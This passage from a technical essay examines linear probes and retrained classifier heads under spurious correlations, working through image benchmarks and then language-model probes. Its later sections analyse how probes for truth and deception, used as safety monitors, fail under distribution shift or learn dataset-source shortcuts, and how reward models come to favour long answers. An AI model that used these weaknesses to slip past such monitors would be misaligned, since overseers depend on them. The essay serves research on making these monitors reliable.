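| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
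| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it could do nearly as well on meaningless tags. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much more selective, while dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably do so. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

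Critics have questioned the control task more than the worry behind it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single tag, so the best model for the control only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that features can't contain information about random tags. Its own probe reached 74.5% on them, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although its other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure that it says doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, still treats control tasks as a standard baseline.

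The idea has to be adapted for photographs. If every image gets its own random label, all heads will score at chance on new images, so the test can detect leaks between the training and test images but not memorisation. For Waterbirds, a closer equivalent would randomly label each species "waterbird" or "landbird" and test the head on new photographs of the same species. A high score would mean that the head could have learned the real task species by species, without any general feature for waterbirds.

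*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses another control that would work well here. Its probes could have succeeded just by detecting where in a chain of reasoning a state came from, so it shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The equivalent on Waterbirds is to shuffle the labels among images with the same background, which preserves any link between background and label but removes every other link. The accuracy of a head fitted to the shuffled data then shows how accurate the OOD head could have been using the background alone. With balanced groups, it should be about 50%.

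### Does the new head still use the spurious feature?

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Coloured patches attached to the patient's skin appear in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images and in none of the 2,513 malignant images. Le and colleagues created the missing group by pasting patches onto 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing.

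They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM and retrained its head on 240 validation images, 60 from each group. These are average accuracies over five runs:

| Group | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a 21.5-point gain for the group that was originally worst, malignant lesions without a patch. But benign lesions without a patch lost 16.6 points and became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose by only about 13 points.

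They then examined the new head in three ways. First, they counted its zero weights, which made up 96% of the weights on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. They took the zeros as a sign that DFR had removed many irrelevant features. But DFR's ℓ₁ penalty produces zeros anyway, and it may drop one of two useful features that carry the same information.

Second, they drew class activation maps, which show where in an image the score comes from. A ResNet-50 averages its features over the positions in the image, so the score is also an average over positions:

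score = average over positions *p* of [w₁f₁(*p*) + … + wₙfₙ(*p*)] + w₀

The map shows the sum in brackets at each position. Le and colleagues published maps for three benign images with patches. In all three, the lesion contributed more after retraining. The patch no longer contributed in one image, but it still did in the other two, though less than the lesion.

Third, they looked at individual features and found three kinds. Some responded mainly to patches, bare skin or the edges of the image, and DFR had given these zero weight. Others responded to the lesion whether or not there was a patch. The rest responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these.

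The switching features limit what a new head can do because they stop responding to the lesion as soon as a patch appears. When a patch is present, the head has to rely on other features to detect the lesion. If a feature instead added the lesion and patch signals together, the head could subtract a patch-only feature to recover the lesion signal.

Le and colleagues caution that the findings don't extend to other datasets in general, that activation maps may be inaccurate, and that looking at the lesion is only a rough test of using it properly. They also leave open whether logistic regression or the backbone causes the problem. The maps and features are selected examples, and without a count of the switching features it's hard to know how much they matter.

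Later work supports the weaker claim that DFR's head isn't always the best one. For example, Holstege and colleagues improved DFR on Waterbirds with whitening. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that retraining works by reducing the weight on the spurious part of the network relative to the core part. When the correlation is strong, the spurious feature remains decodable from the hidden layer even after long training, so a new head can still use it.

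### Shortcuts in the shifted sample

The group accuracies in the ISIC table suggest a different problem. If the original head had treated any patch as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a malignant lesion should have lowered accuracy, but it made almost no difference (64.4% and 65.0%). After retraining, accuracy was almost 13 points higher with the pasted patch. The published counts are consistent with a test set that contains the same 479 malignant lesions twice, once with a patch and once without. If so, the patch itself caused the rise.

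A likely explanation, though not one that Le and colleagues offer, is that the new head had learned to recognise pasted patches. Every patch on a malignant lesion in the retraining sample was pasted, and every patch on a benign one was real. If pasting leaves a visible trace, such as a sharp edge, that trace predicts malignancy perfectly in a sample whose four groups are exactly equal in size. A head that took every patch as a sign of malignancy would have done worse on benign lesions with patches than without, but this one did better. (The benign lesions with patches may also just be easier to classify.)

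*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) instead replaces the same patches with clean skin from elsewhere. According to the paper, its method reduced the model's reliance on the patches with only ten cleaned samples. The paper does not replicate the DFR experiment, and cleaning can leave traces too. A good precaution is to edit images of both classes in the same way, so that signs of editing don't predict the label.

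Class balance also affects the ISIC result. Malignant lesions make up 12% of the training images but half of the retraining sample, which makes the new head more likely to predict "malignant". On images without patches, the average of the two class accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, because a drop in accuracy on benign lesions offset most of the gain on malignant ones.

A change in class balance can produce a large *b* without any spurious feature. For example, the only feature might be the noisy bird feature x_c from earlier, with no background, while waterbirds make up 10% of the ID data and half of the OOD data. The ID head then learns the score 2x_c − 2.20, so it predicts "waterbird" only when x_c exceeds 1.10.

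| Head | Waterbirds | Landbirds | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID head | 46.1% | 98.2% | 72.1% |
| OOD head | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Here *b* is 12 points and the worse class gains 38. To separate this effect from the spurious correlation, fit a third head c_r on ID data reweighted to the OOD class proportions:

b = [acc_o(f, c_r) − acc_o(f, c_i)] + [acc_o(f, c_o) − acc_o(f, c_r)]

The first bracket measures the effect of class balance and the second measures everything else that differs between the samples. In this example, the second is zero.

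### What a failed head leaves open

Features can contain information in a form that a linear head can't use. For example, no linear head can classify correctly from the second feature in Shah and colleagues' theorem, but a head that squares the feature first is always right. If a linear head fails, a head with a small hidden layer is therefore worth trying.

The nonlinear head needs its own control. Hewitt and Liang note that if the features preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. One such control is to fit the same head to an untrained backbone with the same architecture. If it does just as well there, its success on the trained backbone doesn't show that training made the feature available.

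The information may also be easier to extract from an earlier layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze published networks and fitted a linear head at each layer, once with in-distribution (ID) data and once with shifted data. The table gives worst-group accuracies. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one spurious feature.

| | ID data, last layer | ID data, earlier layer | Shifted data, last layer | Shifted data, earlier layer |
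|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

With the full shifted sample, using earlier layers helped only a little. With 3% or less of the sample, earlier layers scored 5.7 points higher on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. A low score from a small shifted sample may therefore depend on which layer was used as well as on the sample.

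On coloured digits, the best earlier layer of a ResNet-18 beat the last layer by 16.8 points even with plenty of shifted data, while in a vision transformer the difference was only 1.1 points. Uselis and Oh chose the best earlier layer for both comparisons using the test data itself, which favours the earlier layers because there are several to choose from. They report similar findings with nonlinear heads and after controlling for the number of features in each layer.

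Each layer computes its output from the one before, so a later layer can't contain more information about the image than an earlier one. If a head works better on an earlier layer, the layers above it have either discarded the feature or made it harder to extract. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is too specialised to the training data. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, the last layer placed new images from minority groups further from the same group's training images than earlier layers did. In such cases, the fault is only in the top layers of the backbone, and attaching the head lower down may avoid it.

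*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) selects a sparse set of features from across all layers of the network and fits a classifier to them on group-balanced validation data. This helps when useful features are spread over several layers, but it also gives the head more ways to fit a small sample by chance.

More or better training examples may also be enough to fix a failed head. On the symmetric Squares dataset, for instance, DFR failed but CFKD succeeded with the same backbone.

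### Other shifts and other methods

The result applies only to the shift in the sample, so a *b* measured on one shift shouldn't be quoted as a property of the backbone. A head fitted to images with random backgrounds learns to discount backgrounds, but it may still depend on texture, lighting or the make of the camera. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of a vision transformer on ordinary and stylised images. This raised the model's shape bias and its accuracy on corrupted photographs, but not its accuracy on artistic renditions.

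The OOD head's accuracy also doesn't predict how the classifier now in use will perform, because that classifier still has its old head. The relevant figure is the old head's accuracy on shifted data. Even if you deploy the OOD head, its measured accuracy predicts performance only on data like the sample it was trained on.

Comparisons with other methods depend on which labels each method used. The next table adds two methods that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with DFR. Just Train Twice trains one network to find difficult examples, then a second that gives those examples more weight. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the group labels in the validation set to infer those in the training set. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

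| Method | Use of labelled groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Tuning only | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Training and tuning | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| DFR | Training and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR beats Just Train Twice on every dataset, but it trains on group labels that Just Train Twice uses only for tuning. Against the method that uses the same labels in a similar way, DFR wins two comparisons and loses two. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has group labels should use them to improve the model and not just to tune it. That's good advice for building a classifier, but it doesn't make the comparison with Just Train Twice fair. Even when Uselis and Oh fitted heads to in-distribution data, they used labelled shifted data to choose the layer.

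### What a sound report should state

- The accuracy of the network's own head, the refitted ID head and the OOD head on the same shifted images, for each group.
- The backbone's pretraining, and the accuracy of the same kind of head on the backbone before task training and on an untrained one.
- How the shifted sample was made, including its class proportions, the size of each group and any editing of the images.
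- The result of a control with shuffled or arbitrary labels.
- How often the original and the new head change their answers when only the spurious feature changes.
- If the OOD head fails, the results with more examples, a small nonlinear head and earlier layers, all chosen without the test data.
- Which labelled shifted data each method used, for tuning as well as for training.

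## Does the same test work on language models?

A language model also has a backbone and a linear head, but its head predicts the next token (a word or part of one). To turn the model into a classifier, researchers often freeze it and train a separate linear head, called a probe, on its activations, which are the vectors its layers compute.

The labelled examples then affect only the probe. A confound among them can't spoil the features, as it did for the supervised backbone on MNIST-CIFAR. Pretraining either gave the model a linearly decodable version of the core feature or it didn't. (The BERT classifiers for MultiNLI and CivilComments were a different case, since their training changed the whole network.)

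### Layer, token and pooling

An image classifier's head receives one vector per image. A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so fitting a probe requires choosing a layer and a way to reduce the token vectors to one.

The best layer to probe is often earlier than the last. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, fitted probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks and got the best results with ordinary methods at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, about halfway up. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports in one place that the last layer performed slightly worse, and in another that it performed no better than chance. If the second account is right, a researcher who tried only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that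 the model doesn't encode what the probe was trained to detect.

The simplest choice of token is the last one, because in these models only its vector can draw on the whole text, but the probe may then learn how texts end. Kantamneni and colleagues examined one such task, telling human writing from ChatGPT's, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands, often with a recognisable meaning. One of these directions, called a feature, was enough to separate the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset tended to end in a full stop while the human ones tended to end in a space. Ordinary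 logistic regression had learned the same shortcut, since it responded most strongly to punctuation on other text.

The main alternative is to average over all the tokens, which makes the result depend on length. Suppose that one word gives the answer away and adds 1 to some coordinate of its own token's vector. In a text of 20 tokens, the average rises by 0.05, but in a text of 2,000 tokens it rises by only 0.0005. A head fitted to short texts would hardly register the word in a long one, even though the backbone responded to it in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a pooled probe that learns which tokens to weight:

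score = α₁(v·x₁) + α₂(v·x₂) + … + α_T(v·x_T), where α_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s)

Here x_t is the vector of token *t*, and *q* and *v* are learned. This avoids some of the dilution, but the score is no longer linear in the activations.

Topic and style can become spurious features, as the background does in Waterbirds. If most of the true statements in a training set are about cities and most of the false ones are about animals, topic predicts truth. Style is harder to anticipate. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the best single SAE feature for recognising headlines from the Obama years responded to strings of numbers and had an AUC of 0.78.

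### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues compared two heads on Pythia-70M, each fitted to a different dataset built from *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Both heads take the frozen model's activations, averaged over the tokens of each biography.

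They also repaired the first head without using any balanced labels:

1. For each SAE feature inside the model, they estimated how much the loss on the ambiguous set would change if they set the feature to zero. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.
2. They inspected the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of them, for example, responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely.
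3. They set those 55 features to zero and ran the old head on the altered activations.
4. As an optional last step, they refitted the head on the ambiguous set with the features still removed.

The table gives accuracies on balanced data. The middle column shows how accurately the same predictions identify gender, so 50% means they carry no information about it.

| Head | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
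|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on the ambiguous set | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Same head, 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Refitted on the ambiguous set after removal | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Fitted on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The linear head bias *b* is 93.0 − 61.9 = 31.1 points on average and 67.5 points on the worst group. Pythia-70M therefore encoded profession well, but the first head used that information poorly.

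The first two columns also give the accuracy on each half of the balanced set. A correct answer about a male professor or female nurse counts in both columns, while a correct answer about a female professor or male nurse counts only in the first. Because the groups are equal in size, accuracy on the first pair is profession + gender − 50, and accuracy on the second pair is profession − gender + 50. The first head got 99.3% of the stereotypical biographies right and 24.5% of the others. The balanced head got 92.4% and 93.6%. As with DFR on images, the new head lost some accuracy on the majority but gained much more on the exceptions.

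The head in the second row kept its original weights and classified 88.5% of the biographies correctly once the gender features were removed. It must already have given profession considerable weight, much as the Waterbirds heads recognised birds on grey backgrounds. Refitting can't show this, because it changes the weights.

The third row is more surprising, because that head never trained on a male nurse or a female professor. With most of the gender information removed, profession was the best remaining way to fit the ambiguous set. The human judgements in step 2 took the place of balanced labels, which worked only because SAE features are fairly easy to interpret. When Marks and colleagues instead used balanced data to pick the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy, and removed those, the head reached just 75.5% accuracy, and 41.5% on the worst group.

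### The same task on larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to two Gemma models with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their Pythia figures for the original head match those of Marks and colleagues to the decimal, so they may have copied the figures rather than remeasured them.

| Model | Profession, confounded head | Profession, balanced head | Worst group, confounded head | Worst group, balanced head |
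|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6 | 95.1 | 4.1 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8 | 95.7 | 23.4 | 90.5 |

If both heads used the same activations, as in the original experiment, *b* is 25.5 points for Pythia-70M and 24.9 for the larger model, which is more than a hundred times its size. A confounded head thus had nearly as much room for error on the larger model.

The 4.1% probably reflects a badly placed threshold rather than a much worse failure than Pythia's 24.4%. Yin and colleagues describe their gender column differently from Marks and colleagues, but if it measures the same thing, the confounded head on Gemma-2-2B got 40.1% of the exceptions right, compared with Pythia's 24.5%. Since one exception group was at 4.1%, the other must then have been at 76.1%. Moving the threshold would have raised the first figure and lowered the second.

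Removing gender features without refitting the head also worked less well on these models. With the method of Marks and colleagues, profession accuracy was 72.8% on Gemma-2-2B and 77.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Refitting the head on the confounded data then raised these figures to 94.2% and 96.0%. The same arithmetic suggests another threshold problem on Gemma-2-2B, where accuracy was 43.7% on one exception group and about 98.7% on the other. Setting features to zero can shift every score in one direction, and the old constant w₀ doesn't compensate for the shift.

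### Tweets from two sources

The researchers created the confound in the biographies, whereas Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) studied one already present in the data, in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*. *Sentiment140* contains 1.6 million tweets labelled according to their emoticons, which were then removed from the text, and 359 tweets labelled positive or negative by hand. The two collections also differ in subject, because the hand-labelled tweets mention topics from a chosen list.

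Vargas and colleagues fitted two heads on the last layer of GPT-2, one with 20,000 emoticon-labelled tweets and the other with 300 hand-labelled ones. They tested the first on all 359 hand-labelled tweets and the second on the 59 left over, repeating this with 50 different splits. They did the same with a GPT-2 with random weights, and also fitted heads to predict which collection a tweet came from.

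| What the head predicts | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, fitted on emoticon-labelled tweets | 53.6 | 78.7 |
| Sentiment, fitted on hand-labelled tweets | 57.8 | 86.3 |
| Which collection the tweet came from | 86.9 | 91.4 |

For the pretrained model, *b* is 86.3 − 78.7 = 7.6 points. The published error margins are below 1 point, but they leave out the sampling error, which is about 2 points for 359 tweets, so the gap is probably real but imprecisely measured. It may also be an underestimate, because the second head's accuracy rose by about 8% in relative terms when Vargas and colleagues increased its sample from 100 to 300 tweets.

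An ordinary comparison of ID and OOD accuracy would not have revealed this fault. The emoticon-trained head was 76.4% accurate on held-out tweets labelled the same way and 78.7% on the hand-labelled ones, so accuracy improved under the shift. The shift sensitivity *s* is 76.4 − 86.3 = −9.9 points. Unreliable labels may explain the negative value, since emoticons are a poor guide to sentiment; one tweet labelled negative calls somebody "the best". Vargas and colleagues also suspect that the hand-labelled tweets are closer to GPT-2's pretraining text.

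Vargas and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole of GPT-2 on the emoticon-labelled tweets. The fine-tuned model reached 84.1% accuracy on the hand-labelled tweets, and refitting its head on hand-labelled tweets raised this only to 84.7%. The fine-tuned features may be slightly worse than the original ones, which supported 86.3%, but the difference is within the error margins. They report that the simple probe significantly outperformed fine-tuning (p = 0.007). However, their test detects any difference between two distributions, including a difference in spread. The probe's accuracies vary more from run to run partly because each comes from 59 tweets instead of 359, so the p-value doesn't establish that the probe is better on average.

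A probe identified a tweet's source with 91.4% accuracy on pretrained GPT-2 and 86.9% on a network with random weights. Pretraining therefore added only 4.5 points, which is weak evidence that it taught GPT-2 to recognise the two collections. A random network apparently preserves enough information about a tweet's words, length and punctuation for a linear head to use. For sentiment, pretraining added 28.5 points, which is much better evidence of a learned feature.

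This also shows how easily a head can pick up the source of a text. If a deception dataset takes its honest answers from one collection and its deceptive answers from another, a probe could score around 90% by detecting which collection each answer came from. A similar score on a model with random weights would be a warning that this may be happening, and the check is easy to run.

### Probes for truth, deception and harm

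Researchers have trained many probes to detect properties that matter for safety, such as whether a statement is true or whether a model is being deceptive. These probes often do worse on new datasets.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) comes closest to the OOD probe. It compares probes trained on a source dataset with probes trained on the target dataset, which correspond to the ID head and the OOD head. It breaks the activations into principal components, the uncorrelated directions of variation in the source data. A search found 8 to 15 components on which a source-trained probe nearly matched a target-trained one. The source data therefore contained enough information to fit a good head for the target, and the other components evidently made the source-trained head worse on the target.

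That doesn't yet give a practical repair, because the search chose the components using target labels. Components selected by the size of either probe's weights didn't transfer better than the full activations. A language model judge recovered part of the right selection without target data.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes only on the original data, then tested them under eight shifts, including translation into other languages and the replacement of historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression often generalised better than probes on SAE features. But because they did not retrain the probes on shifted data, we can't tell whether its remaining drop in performance came from the probe or from the features beneath it.

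One failure was traced to a single SAE feature. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Retraining can't fix a head that uses only this feature. The full activations may still encode the phrase in French, and fitting a head to them on French sentences would show whether they do.

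Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether spurious features explained why the SAE probes lost AUC on shifted data. Removing features that another model judged irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost, so the researchers conclude that spurious correlations weren't the main cause. That conclusion is reasonable for probes with only eight features, but the result doesn't rule out a badly weighted head on the full activations.

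Other studies document failures without this comparison:

- *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop for probes of language proficiency on new collections of learners' writing, and suggests that the probes had picked up language and topic.
- *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that probes for harmful requests flag 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't suit another.
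- *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets one probe's loss of performance, on moving from the last token to all tokens, as reliance on cues that don't generalise.
- *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of several turns.

These explanations are plausible, but a drop in a fixed probe's performance doesn't show what caused it. The threshold problem is the easiest to check, since refitting only w₀ would show how much of the error it causes. AUC can't reveal a threshold problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

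Truthfulness poses a further difficulty, because an OOD head fitted to one new domain could give a misleading result. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that Llama-2-7B may represent truth differently in different domains, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examines how the separation between true and false statements degrades as they become less like the pretraining text. For example, a coordinate might be +1 for true and −1 for false among plain statements, but have the opposite sign among negated ones. A head fitted to plain statements would then get every negated one wrong, while a head fitted to negated statements would get them all right. That makes *b* 100 points, which seems to put the whole fault in the head, but no single head can use this coordinate for both kinds of statement. Fitting another head to a mixture of the two would expose the problem.

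### Reward models and length

A reward model is a language model with a linear head that gives each answer a single score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and then use its scores to train other models. With *f*₁ and *f*₂ as the features of the two answers, the usual model of the preference is

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−w·(f₁ − f₂)))

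This is logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, so the noisy-core argument applies. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 70% of pairs, and a feature records only which answer is longer, as +1 or −1. If this feature is independent of the evidence about quality once the preference is known, its best weight is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

A reward model that favours long answers may therefore have a faulty head, but the fault could also be in the backbone, which training usually changes too. To locate the fault, one could run the OOD probe on pairs of answers in which length doesn't predict the winner. Choosing those pairs takes more care than balancing backgrounds in Waterbirds, because a longer answer is sometimes better when it contains more of what the reader needs. A head that ignored length completely could do worse at predicting what people want.

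### How far do the image results carry over?

The finding that a confounded head can make poor use of good features holds clearly for the biographies and more modestly for the tweets. In the biographies, balanced data helps the worst group about as much as it did in CelebA. But that task has only two professions, and gender is an obvious confound that the researchers chose in advance. Truth and deception have less definite labels, and nobody can list every topic or habit of style that might correlate with them.

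The evidence on how training affects the features applies less well to language models. Most of these experiments used frozen models, so they test what pretraining encoded, not how training on a confounded task changes the model. The exception is fine-tuned GPT-2, where refitting the head recovered almost nothing.

Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in the biography experiments, dates from 2024 and is small by present standards. For current large models, the most useful missing comparison is to fit an ID head and an OOD head for truth or deception to the same activations, with equal sample sizes and class proportions, and test both on several unrelated datasets. Repeating this before and after fine-tuning would show whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant or a reward model also changes what a linear head can recover.
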